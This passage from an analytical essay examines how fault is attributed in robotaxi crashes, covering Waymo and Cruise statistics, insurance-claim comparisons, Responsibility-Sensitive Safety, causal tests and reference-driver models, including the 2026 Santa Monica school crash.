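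The last column of the table also leaves out what may be Waymo's worst mistake of the period. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it safely. After more than two minutes, an SUV trying to pass it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The Waymo touched nothing, so it was neither the striking nor the struck vehicle. The writers first grouped the crash with those where nobody hit the Waymo, but they discuss it at length as Waymo's error.

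They conclude that when Waymo's cars do make mistakes, these are nearly always mistakes of excessive caution, such as stopping in the wrong place or for too long. If so, sorting crashes by who hit whom is particularly likely to miss these mistakes, because a car that stops too readily will mostly be hit by others. The reviews also cannot show how common such mistakes are. A 71% share of stationary or rear-struck cars could mean that the cars stop too often, or that they seldom crash in other ways. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars about 40% less often per mile than they did human drivers' cars, though with so few crashes the difference could be due to chance. This finding makes widespread needless braking less likely, but the cars could still brake needlessly in certain situations.

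Some of the disagreement would remain even with complete data. At least one Waymo was in a no-stopping zone when another vehicle hit it. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told the newsletter that one could ask either whether stopping there was lawful or "would a taxi stop here?" Taxi drivers often stop where they shouldn't, so the crash could count against Waymo under the first test but not the second.

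## Rates that count only at-fault crashes

A company that thinks other drivers are to blame for most of its cars' crashes can publish a rate that counts only the crashes its cars were responsible for. That rate is worth knowing, but comparing it fairly with human driving requires sorting human drivers' crashes by the same rule, and usually nobody has done that.

### The missing human share

The involvement rate ratio is the system's crashes per mile divided by human drivers' crashes per mile. Since an attributed rate is the involvement rate times the share attributed,

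at-fault rate ratio = involvement rate ratio × (share attributed to the system ÷ share attributed to human drivers)

Comparing at-fault crash rates for Waymo and human drivers requires each group's overall crash rate and the share of its crashes that were its fault. The IIHS study supplies all of these except the human share. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles (64 in about 50 million miles), 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Of those 64 crashes, Teoh and colleagues attributed 5 definitely and 5 possibly to the Waymo car, a share of 8% to 16%. They did not code contributors for the roughly 900,000 human crash involvements, which came from police databases.

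It is tempting to set Waymo's 5 or 10 crashes against all the human ones. That gives 0.10 or 0.20 per million miles against 4.06, or 95% to 98% fewer. But this calculation puts the human share at 100%, as if every driver in the police data had caused the crash, including those hit while waiting at a red light. If we assume that human drivers are the primary contributor in 60% of their crashes, the reduction is 92% to 96%:

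| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |
| Attributed to the driver or system | 0.10 to 0.20 | 2.44 (assuming 60%) | 92% to 96% fewer |
| Attributed to someone or something else | 1.08 to 1.18 | 1.62 (assuming 60%) | 27% to 33% fewer |

The 60% is only an assumption, but the IIHS data allow a rough check. If exactly one driver is responsible for each crash, human drivers are responsible for all their single-vehicle crashes, half of their involvements in two-vehicle crashes and at most a third of their involvements in larger ones. Weighting these shares by how common each crash type was gives about 54%, which changes the reduction to 91% to 95%. The Waymo counts of 5 and 10 crashes add more uncertainty because they are so small. Allowing for chance in those counts widens the range to roughly 85% to 99%.

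The last row of the table shows how often the cars get into crashes that others cause, which depends partly on how predictably the cars drive. A company that publishes only its at-fault rate leaves this row out. Including it also limits the effect of a wrong attribution, because if a coder wrongly clears the Waymo car, the crash moves from the second row to the third but stays in the table.

Unequal standards can skew the at-fault ratio even when every crash is recorded. Suppose a robotaxi fleet and a group of human drivers drive equally well, and each has 100 crashes over the same distance. On each side, 30 crashes are clearly that side's fault, 20 are arguable and 50 are clearly someone else's fault. The company counts only the 30 clear cases as its own. The police, who have to name someone, also blame the human drivers for their 20 arguable crashes. The company can then report 30 at-fault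 crashes against the human drivers' 50, or 40% fewer, although its fleet drives no better.

Researchers can unintentionally judge fault differently for automated cars and human drivers. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, describe a Waymo study in which the company's car was stationary in 55% of crashes, "which means the fault was with the other vehicle driver". That is usually right, though a car that had stopped in a freeway lane could be at fault. The larger problem is that a fair comparison would have to apply the same rule to human drivers, who are also often hit while stationary.

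### Cruise's "primary contributor" figure

Cruise (2023) announced in April that its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions in their first million driverless miles than human drivers in a comparable environment, and in 92% fewer "as the primary contributor". In September it raised the figures to 65% and 94%, according to Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023).

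The human crash rate came from an unusually detailed study in which researchers from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) and Virginia Tech recorded 5.6 million miles of driving by human ridehail drivers in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018. UMTRI (2023) explains that national data are a poor match for slow, dense city traffic because they include only crashes reported to the police, which leaves out most minor ones. The study found 64.9 crashes per million miles.

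The data did not establish who had contributed to the crashes, so Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* assumed that the average driver is the primary contributor half the time, because most crashes involve two vehicles and one party is generally responsible. Halving the crash rate of 64.9 gives 32.45. The assumption seems fair, and if anything slightly unfavorable to Cruise. The national figures the paper quotes, 13.2 million crashes involving 23.6 million vehicles, would imply a share of 56%, and the Virginia Tech portion of the data showed slightly more than 50%.

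The weaker part is the count for Cruise's own cars. Working backwards from the percentages shows how small it was:

| | April 2023 | September 2023 | Human crashes per million miles (September) | Implied Cruise collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All collisions | 54% fewer | 65% fewer | 64.9 | about 23 |
| Primary contributor | 92% fewer | 94% fewer | 32.45 | about 2 |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 73% fewer | 74% fewer | 11.76 | about 3 |

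Cruise's cars had 36 collisions in all. The company said it had matched its detection threshold to that of the human data, because its sensors can register a light tap of the hand. This probably removed 13 of the collisions from the count. The April percentages fit the same three counts if the human rate used then was about 50 crashes per million miles. The improvement from 54% to 65% therefore seems to come from a higher estimate of how often humans crash.

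The 94% depends on about two collisions out of 23, a count so small that chance makes it compatible with anything from 78% to 99%. Cruise also investigated each collision itself and called its car the primary contributor if the car had "contributed more to a collision outcome than the other party". An outsider might have judged some collisions differently. Teoh and colleagues coded 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes and considered its car the primary contributor in 6 and possibly in 3 more, or up to 22%, compared with the 9% implied by Cruise's figures. The two sets of crashes differ, and the IIHS set leaves out the most minor ones, but a 22% share would lower the 94% to about 85%.

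Chen and Shladover also question the overall human rate. They suspect the study counted some crashes twice when it merged the two universities' records, and that it chose the higher of two citywide rates. Either would make human drivers look worse. In their own comparison, driverless Cruise cars had more crashes per million miles in San Francisco than Uber drivers had in 2020, though they warn the samples are too small to show whether the automated cars are more or less safe. The automated cars' records probably also include a larger share of minor crashes than Uber's do.

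An at-fault rate would not show whether Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers. If they crashed 50% more often but were at fault in 22% of their crashes, compared with 54% for human drivers, Cruise could still truthfully report an at-fault crash rate 39% lower than that of human drivers.

Only one collision in the first million miles led to a reported injury. A Cruise car was turning left across traffic when an oncoming driver went straight from a turn-only lane, at more than 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. The police held the other driver responsible, but Cruise still changed its software to drive more defensively in that situation and issued a recall. A rate that counted only crashes the police blamed on the Cruise car would have left this one out, even though Cruise's engineers learned more from it than from any other.

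Similar headline figures can also measure different things. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo also cites a 94% reduction, over more than 220 million miles. But Waymo's figure covers crashes with serious injuries, while Cruise's covers crashes of any severity that Cruise blamed mainly on its own car.

### Liability claims as a common standard

Insurance data can provide both shares at once. In a liability claim, someone demands that the person who caused damage or injury, or that person's insurer, pay for it. People seldom file claims against drivers they have no hope of blaming, so Waymo (2024) treats claims as "a proxy for at-fault collisions". Waymo worked with Swiss Re, which insures other insurers and has claims records for many ordinary drivers.

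| | First study (2023) | Second study (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo miles with no human driver | 3.8 million | 25.3 million |
| Places | San Francisco and Phoenix | The same, plus Los Angeles and Austin |
| Property damage claims | 76% fewer | 88% fewer |
| Bodily injury claims | None | 92% fewer |

Swiss Re drew the human baseline for the second study from over 500,000 claims and more than 200 billion miles. The study also compared Waymo with recent human-driven cars that have modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports reductions relative to these cars of 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury.

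Insurance claims are useful because roughly the same process produces the numbers for Waymo and for human drivers. Someone who has suffered a loss decides whether to ask for money, and adjusters apply the same state's negligence law whether or not the other car had a driver. Waymo's engineers do not choose which crashes count. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the first study also argued that claims are better than police reports because people report them more often and to a more consistent standard, and because they contain information about causes.

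The results agree fairly well with the crash data. If Waymo has 68% fewer crashes and 88% fewer property claims, the formula implies that its share of responsibility is about 38% of the human share. With a human share of 54%, Waymo would be liable in about a fifth of its crashes. The IIHS coders put its share at 8% to 16%. An exact match is unlikely because the two studies cover different periods and levels of damage, but it is reassuring that the judgments of adjusters and researchers lead to similar figures.

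Chen and Shladover raise two objections to the first study. Swiss Re had to estimate how far the insured drivers travelled, and the study pooled San Francisco with Phoenix, two very different places to drive. The first objection matters less than it may seem. Waymo had 0.78 property claims per million miles and the human drivers an estimated 3.26, a reduction of 76%. If the humans had driven 20% further than Swiss Re estimated, the reduction would still be 71%. The pooling is harder to dismiss, because a strong result in Phoenix could hide a weaker one in San Francisco.

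The counts are also small. At 0.78 claims per million miles, the first study had about three property claims. At that study's human rate, 25.3 million miles would produce about 82 claims, so an 88% reduction means roughly ten Waymo claims.

Claims miss several kinds of crash. Drivers often settle a scratched bumper in cash, or decide that a claim isn't worth a higher premium. A car that damages only itself creates no liability claim, however badly it was driving. Disputed cases are a particular problem because they can skew Waymo's count in either direction. A driver who knows that the robotaxi recorded everything may not bother with a weak claim that would have been worth trying against another motorist. Others may be keener to claim from a rich company than from a neighbour. A settlement may only mean that paying was cheaper than going to court. Injury claims can take years to arrive and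 resolve, so recent miles always look somewhat better than they will later.

Applying the same legal standard to both sides also gives both the same blind spots. Because the law presumes the following driver negligent in a rear-end crash, a claims study could easily have missed the needless braking that led to the Cruise and Zoox recalls. Claims are good evidence of how often a car is legally at fault, but they don't reliably show whether its driving causes others to make mistakes.

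### What insurers still want

Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, about eight times the 25.3 million miles in the second claims study. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*, a paper on setting premiums for automated vehicles, still used the 2024 study as its claims benchmark in June 2026, and no larger study seems to have replaced it.

US insurers are interested but not yet satisfied. In its *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), submitted to the Senate, the trade group NAMIC wrote that "legitimate questions remain about the completeness and reliability of industry-reported data". It supports a bill that would make companies report their mileage to NHTSA. Five months later, after the IIHS study came out, NAMIC said that insurers still needed credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before they could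 price automated miles differently from human ones (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Repair costs matter more to an insurer than to a safety researcher, because a fleet could cause few crashes and still be expensive to insure if each one was costly.

Insurers also worry about how they will establish fault. NAMIC expects a crash between an automated car and a human driver to involve several policies and "complicated, difficult, and fact specific liability questions". It has also pointed out that no clear legal framework determines who owns the vehicle's data or who may see it. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), another trade group, wants automated systems to record their actions and reproduce that record after a crash, as a driver would from memory. APCIA's *Insuring Autonomy* (2026), a presentation to state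 legislators, says that a fault model built on human negligence "becomes difficult to apply" when nobody was driving.

The number of successful claims depends on the law as well as the driving, which affects its use as a safety measure. APCIA lists several approaches for lawmakers and courts. They could treat the automated system as a negligent driver, as the plaintiff argued in *Nilsson v. Cruise Automation*. They could make the manufacturer pay regardless of negligence, or give it immunity, both of which APCIA opposes as blanket rules. Or they could follow Britain in making the car's insurer pay without proof of negligence. If a US state switched from negligence to the British rule, paid claims against a robotaxi fleet would probably rise immediately. If it granted immunity, they would fall to almost nothing. Researchers would need to limit a comparison to places and years in which both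 sides faced the same rule.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

So far, people have attributed fault after a crash. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver assistance and self-driving technology, proposed building the attribution into the car. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, calls this idea Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is meant to keep a car from causing crashes, which is a weaker goal than keeping it out of all crashes.

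The simplest case is one car following another. RSS defines a safe distance, large enough that the rear car can stop in time even if the front car brakes as hard as it can. When the gap is smaller, the situation is "dangerous" and the rear car must make a "proper response" by braking at no less than a set rate after a set reaction time. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that if a collision follows, the party that failed to respond properly is responsible.

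The minimum safe distance is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² ÷ 2*b* − *w*² ÷ 2*B*

or zero if this is negative. Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *w* the front car's, *t* is the rear car's reaction time, *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time, *b* is the least it will then brake, and *B* is the hardest the front car might brake. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car needs to stop.

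Suppose one car is following another, both at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second). The rear car takes half a second to react, accelerates at up to 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4, while the front car might brake at 8. The rear car could travel 6.7 metres at its original speed while reacting, another 0.25 metres from accelerating, and 26.0 metres while braking. Subtracting the 11.2 metres the front car travels while braking gives a safe distance of about 22 metres.

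Whoever chooses those values also decides who is to blame. If the rear car is required to brake at 6 instead of 4, the safe distance drops to 13 metres. A car following at 15 metres is then far enough back, though it would be too close if the value were 4.

Defenders of RSS start from the fact that no car can make itself perfectly safe, because another driver can always run a red light and hit it. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) argues that avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision is "neither meaningful nor possible", and that a car that tried would be too cautious for normal traffic. RSS gives engineers a target they can check. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), there would also be no collisions if everyone on the road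 followed the rules.

A car that is never at fault can still be in many crashes, because many drivers don't follow the rules. The RSS distance rule holds the rear car wholly responsible, whatever the front car does. A robotaxi could brake hard for a shadow every few miles without breaking this rule, and its rate of RSS-responsible crashes could be zero even if drivers ran into it every week. RSS also has a broader principle that a car should avoid a crash when it can do so without causing another. But *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the mathematics, notes that the responsibility principles "are not formally defined conditions". It can prove that a car keeping its distance won't hit the one in front, but argues only informally that the car has met its responsibilities. So the part of RSS that can be checked does not take needless braking into account.

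Early test fleets had roughly this kind of record, whether or not they used anything like RSS. The automated car was at fault in one of the 12 crashes that *Autonomous Vehicles* reviews. In most of the others, the other driver seems to have expected the car to behave differently. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, which covers reports from 2014 to early 2017, found that conventional cars rear-ended automated cars about twice as often as they rear-ended each other.

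*Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* reports that Waymo's cars had 14 crashes over 2.1 million miles up to 2016, and that the other driver was at fault in every one. The cars' at-fault crash rate was therefore zero, yet they were 1.30 times as likely as human-driven cars to be in a minor reported crash. Some or all of that excess may be due to reporting, since Waymo reported every crash and human drivers do not. Waymo's simulations predicted 7 more crashes without safety drivers, all caused by the automated cars, which would have put those cars at fault in 7 of 21 crashes.

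Waymo's driverless cars no longer seem to fit this pattern, given the IIHS finding on how often other vehicles rear-end them. An at-fault rate alone could not have shown this.

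## Asking whether another driver would have avoided the harm

An analyst can judge fault by asking what would have happened with a different driver at the wheel, rather than whether the driver broke a rule. This is counterfactual fault, and the substitute, a person or a model, is the reference driver. Google's engineers made a similar substitution when they simulated what their test cars would have hit if the safety driver had not taken over. The method can detect mistakes that traffic law tends to excuse, such as needless braking. But the verdict depends on which substitute the analyst chooses and when the substitution happens, and a company may announce a result without stating either.

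### The but-for test

Lawyers in Britain, the Commonwealth and the United States usually start with the but-for test, which asks whether the victim would have suffered the same harm without the defendant's action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that the test is appealing because people care whether someone's act made a difference to what happened.

Applying the but-for test to a crash requires an alternative scenario for comparison. If the robotaxi is absent from that scenario, it counts as a but-for cause of every collision it was in, including those in which someone hit it at a red light, so the test only reproduces the number of collisions involving robotaxis. To learn anything about the driving, the analyst has to imagine the robotaxi still on the road but driving differently.

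Even then, the test gives the wrong answer when two causes were each enough to produce the harm. In a firing-squad example from Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), Alice's bullet passes through Ben's heart at the same moment as Cynthia's passes through his brain. Ben would have died if only one of them had fired, so under the but-for test neither shot caused his death. The same would be true of two cars that struck a pedestrian at once if either impact alone would have been fatal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts instead hold each culpable party liable, and they nearly always do so even if the other sufficient cause was a natural event such as an avalanche.

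The test is harder to use for omissions because it doesn't identify which ones matter. If a robotaxi fails to brake and hits a child, braking would have prevented the harm, but so would a parent holding the child's hand or the city building a speed bump. Choosing among these omissions requires a view about who should have acted, and the law generally imposes liability for an omission only on people with a duty to prevent the harm.

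Omissions can also come in pairs. Suppose a robotaxi's software fails to recognise a pedestrian and never brakes, and the company that runs the car has let its brakes wear out. Fixing only the software or only the brakes would not have saved her, because the car needed both to stop. In such cases the courts mostly do follow the but-for test and hold nobody liable, even when both parties had a duty to act. A database that copied their verdict would record the death as nobody's fault, despite the two serious defects.

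### Actual cause in a structural model

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more careful test in 2001 and revised it in 2005. The test represents an event as a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified the test, and this version is the easiest to apply to a crash.

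Suppose a pedestrian is crossing a street with two lanes in the same direction. A robotaxi in the first lane fails to brake and hits her. In the second lane, a van driver is looking at a phone, and the van would have hit her a second later if the robotaxi had let her pass. Five variables describe this, each equal to 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

- *R*: the robotaxi fails to brake.
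- *V*: the van fails to brake.
- *RH*: the robotaxi hits her. This equals *R*.
- *VH*: the van hits her. This is 1 if *V* is 1 and *RH* is 0.
- *I*: she is injured. This is 1 if either vehicle hits her.

In the actual crash, *R*, *V*, *RH* and *I* are 1, and *VH* is 0. The but-for test clears the robotaxi, because with *R* at 0 she walks on and the van hits her. Halpern's definition goes through three steps:

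1. Check that the suspected cause and the harm both happened. The robotaxi did fail to brake, and she was injured.
2. Change the suspected cause, while freezing any other variables you like at the values they actually had. If the harm disappears under some choice of frozen variables, the step succeeds. Here, set *R* to 0 and freeze *VH* at 0, since the van did not in fact hit her. She is then uninjured.
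3. Check that the suspected cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this step, failing to brake while playing music would count as a cause.

The robotaxi's failure to brake therefore caused the injury, but the van driver's inattention did not. Setting *V* to 0 changes nothing because the robotaxi still hits her, and the analyst may not freeze *RH* at 0 because the robotaxi did hit her. The van driver was dangerously careless, but it seems right to say that this carelessness did not cause the injury.

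The earlier versions let the analyst give other variables values they never had, for example by supposing that the van driver was paying attention, so they needed an extra condition to stop the van from also counting as a cause. Halpern's version doesn't need that condition. If both vehicles had struck the pedestrian at the same moment, the cause under his definition would be the two failures together, and each would be part of that cause rather than the cause by itself.

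Halpern knows of "no way to argue convincingly" that any definition of causation, including his own, is the correct one. The results also depend on which variables the analyst includes in the model. An analyst who includes the moment of braking but leaves out the speed of approach cannot find that speed was a cause.

A car can cause an injury without being at fault for it. The robotaxi's failure to brake would be a cause even if the pedestrian had stepped out so late that no driver could have stopped. *Causes and Explanations*, the second part of Halpern and Pearl's original work, mentions a more general definition that considers only alternatives the analyst has declared allowable. The analyst could turn this into a test of fault by allowing only what a reasonable driver might have done, which means choosing a reference driver.

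### The reference driver and the moment of substitution

Comparing the system with a perfect driver, limited only by physics, puts it at fault most often, because such a driver would have avoided many crashes that no human could. Nearly any system meets the standard of a drunk or distracted driver. Most proposals fall in between. The engineer Philip Koopman has suggested that a company should be liable unless its car does as well as an attentive, unimpaired "reasonable human driver", though Chen and Shladover found it unclear how anyone would carry out that evaluation.

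"Average" is the most confusing of the candidates. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), a study by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, points out that a driver who always responded to danger as well as the average person does would probably crash much less than the average person. Real drivers usually respond well but respond badly when they are tired, drunk or looking at a phone, and those lapses cause a large share of crashes. Matching the average response is therefore a harder test than matching the average crash rate.

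The analyst also has to decide when the reference driver takes over. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) when a pedestrian appears 14 metres ahead. If a driver approaches at speed *v*, takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a rate *b*, the car hits the pedestrian at a speed *u* given by

*u*² = *v*² − 2*b*(14 − *vt*)

and stops in time if the right-hand side is zero or negative. With braking at 7 metres per second squared in every case, the results are:

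| Driver | Approach speed | Reaction time | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system | 30 mph | 0.2 seconds | 4.6 m/s (10 mph) |
| Human | 30 mph | 1.0 second | 13.1 m/s (29 mph) |
| Human | 20 mph | 1.0 second | 3.0 m/s (7 mph) |
| Automated system | 20 mph | 0.2 seconds | Stops 6.5 metres short |

In this example, the system does better than a human driver only if the analyst takes the system's approach speed as given. A human who takes over at the moment the pedestrian appears has barely begun to brake before the impact, so the system looks far better. If the human takes over a few seconds earlier and slows down, perhaps because of parked cars that could hide someone, the human does better. Any human who approached at less than about 21 mph would have hit the pedestrian more gently than the system did.

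Both comparisons are legitimate. The first measures only how well the system reacts to an emergency, while the second also measures how well it avoids emergencies. Someone deciding whether the system was at fault needs to know both.

Moving the substitution back creates another problem, because the earlier start helps the substitute driver partly through lucky timing. A driver who slowed to 20 mph three seconds earlier would have been about 27 metres from the pedestrian when she appeared, not 14, and could have stopped easily. But a slower driver would be 14 metres from some other pedestrian at some other moment. Holding the distance fixed, as the table does, removes the luck, but the analyst should state that choice too.

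### Legal standards of avoidability

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 measures safety against a reference driver. The government must write safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles reach a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are neither careful nor competent. British criminal law already uses nearly the same phrase to define dangerous and careless driving. The standard covers every part of driving, so a car that approached a hidden crossing too fast could fall short however quickly it braked. But the Act does not give a reaction time or a braking rate, and its standard concerns the safety of vehicles in general, so it won't settle whether a particular crash was avoidable.

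United Nations Regulation 157 is more specific. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, and it requires them not to cause any "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. To show what counts as preventable, its guidance includes a numerical model of a competent and careful driver. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of about 7.6 metres per second squared. If this driver could have avoided the collision, the automated system must avoid it too.

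Fixed numbers make the test easy to repeat, and a manufacturer can't argue about them afterwards. Scanlon and colleagues object that real reaction times depend on the situation. People brake sooner and harder when the danger grows quickly, and it is often unclear when to start measuring their reaction time. Nobody designed the model for the pedestrian example, but the example shows how much the result depends on the chosen numbers. At 30 mph, a driver who needs 1.15 seconds before braking covers more than 15 metres, so the car would hit the pedestrian at full speed. The test would then count the collision as unpreventable, even for an automated system that could have stopped.

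### Waymo's reconstructed fatal crashes

Waymo has made the most extensive public use of counterfactual tests. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) starts with all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was running a robotaxi service. The researchers obtained records for 92, and an outside engineering firm that did not know who would use the results reconstructed 91. They then excluded vehicles unlike Waymo's minivan, roads that had changed since the crash and roads with speed limits above 45 mph. That left 72 crashes, involving 91 vehicles in which the software could replace the driver.

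The researchers replaced one driver at a time with a simulation of Waymo's software. In each crash, they distinguished the initiator, who made the first surprising move, from the responder, who had to react to it. These roles are separate from legal fault, so a car that stops unexpectedly and gets hit from behind can be the initiator.

| Role that Waymo's software took | Simulations | No collision | Less severe collision | No change |
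|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle struck the Waymo from behind.

The software got a perfect score in the initiator's role because the researchers let it drive as it normally would, and it does not speed, run red lights or drink, so it did not make the mistakes that had started these crashes. That is a real benefit, given how many people die from those mistakes. But a set of human crashes contains only human mistakes, so it can't show how often the software would start a different kind of crash, for example by braking for a shadow or stopping in a freeway lane. The researchers acknowledge that automated cars may have failures of their own.

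The responder results have a selection problem. Every case in the sample ended in a death, so the sample leaves out emergencies in which a human driver responded well and nobody was hurt. Almost any replacement would do better than the drivers in the sample. The software might have failed in some of the emergencies that humans handled, and the study could not have found those failures.

The 2022 study addressed part of this problem by replacing the original driver with a standard one, a model called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) announced two peer-reviewed papers behind the approach, one on response times and one on the benchmark. Scanlon and colleagues describe NIEON as a consistent, always attentive driver who "does not exist in the human population".

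NIEON responds more slowly when danger builds up slowly. For each type of scenario, the researchers marked by hand when the first sign of trouble appeared and when the danger had become clear. A statistical model fitted to real crashes and near-crashes then predicts how long an attentive person would take to respond. After that delay, the model driver brakes, reaching a maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared, and may also swerve left or right.

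NIEON starts from the Waymo car's position and speed once a conflict has begun, so it does not model the driving that led up to the conflict. The researchers state this openly and regard it as a way to isolate emergency reactions from earlier driving.

In 16 of the 39 responder cases, the Waymo car got into a conflict that required urgent braking or steering:

| In the 16 conflicts | Collisions avoided | Reduction in serious injury risk |
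|---|---|---|
| Waymo's software | 12 | 93% |
| NIEON | 10 | 84% |

The difference in avoided collisions comes from two intersection crashes, too few to prove much. Waymo's software also produced a lower injury risk in all six cases where NIEON collided, which is more persuasive. All six involved someone turning left across the car's path. The software did better mainly because it reacted sooner. In three of the six cases, NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before the impact.

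In one left-turn crash described in a footnote to the study, the original human driver had been travelling just below the speed limit. The Waymo car approached at the limit, and so did NIEON, the model meant to represent an ideal driver, because it inherits the Waymo car's approach speed. NIEON could not slow down enough to make up the difference, so its risk of causing serious injury was higher than the original driver's.

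Starting NIEON from the Waymo's own approach to a conflict does not always favor Waymo, though. Waymo's software avoided 20 of the responder crashes by ordinary driving, such as slowing early, before any emergency arose, and NIEON was credited with avoiding all 20 too. A human who approached those places less carefully might have entered more conflicts, so a full comparison could make the software look better or worse. The researchers suggest adding a second reference model for the period before a conflict. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which sets rules about distance, is one existing attempt to cover that period.

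The simulations have other limits. The researchers made only one reconstruction of each crash, although the police files varied in quality. Most of the surrounding traffic is missing, so a swerve that looks safe might have hit a third car. Waymo itself designed the test, chose the reference driver and ran the simulations. However, the researchers assumed that the car's computers process information unusually slowly, which probably worsened Waymo's results.

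Waymo also uses NIEON as a pass mark when it tests new software in thousands of simulated emergencies. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company sets the test's strictness by choosing the model's response time, based on the level of risk it considers acceptable. In the braking example, cutting the human's reaction time from 1.0 to 0.8 seconds lowers the impact speed the system would have to match from 13.1 to 11.6 metres per second. A reader told only that the software beat the model therefore can't tell how strict the test was.

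### The crash near a Santa Monica school

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) uses video to describe the crash. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

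Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said this difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reported the comparison as part of a wider debate about whether automated cars drive better than people.

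Waymo's statement did not include the modelled human's initial speed, reaction time or braking rate, when the child became visible to that human, or a range of uncertainty. The model was presumably NIEON. If Waymo applied it as in the 2022 study, the modelled human would have approached at 17 mph, the same speed as the car.

Some of the missing inputs can be estimated. If the car and the human both approached at 17 mph and braked at 7 metres per second squared, the human would have hit at 14 mph, rather than the car's 6 mph, by starting to brake only about 0.3 seconds later. That assumes a fairly quick human, so there is no sign that Waymo compared its car with a slow driver.

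The approach speed matters more. Suppose the car reacted 0.2 to 0.5 seconds after the girl appeared and the human took 0.3 seconds longer. At the same distance, the outcome for the human would have been roughly as follows:

| Human's approach speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 9 to 10 mph |
| 14 mph | 5 to 8 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops in time |

Waymo's advantage would be smaller if the human had been driving at 15 mph, and would disappear at about 14 mph. A driver passing the queue at 10 mph would not have hit her at all. These figures are rough because Waymo has not published the timings, but they show that the company's claim depends on a difference of only 3 mph in how fast a careful person would have driven past a school at drop-off time.

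NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a federal investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" during this earlier period, given the time of day, the school and the children nearby. NHTSA also mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. It plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including whether they keep to speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. If Waymo's model did inherit the car's speed, its result can't be used to answer NHTSA's main question, because using that speed presupposes that the approach was acceptable.

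Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash, since part of the street near the school has a 15 mph limit. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't establish this. It places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of the 15 mph zone. The car had recently turned at a stop sign and may still have been accelerating. Gentle acceleration could have taken it from 15 mph at the end of the slower zone to 17 mph before it braked. The NTSB has not released the car's speed record, which would show whether it was speeding in the 15 mph zone.

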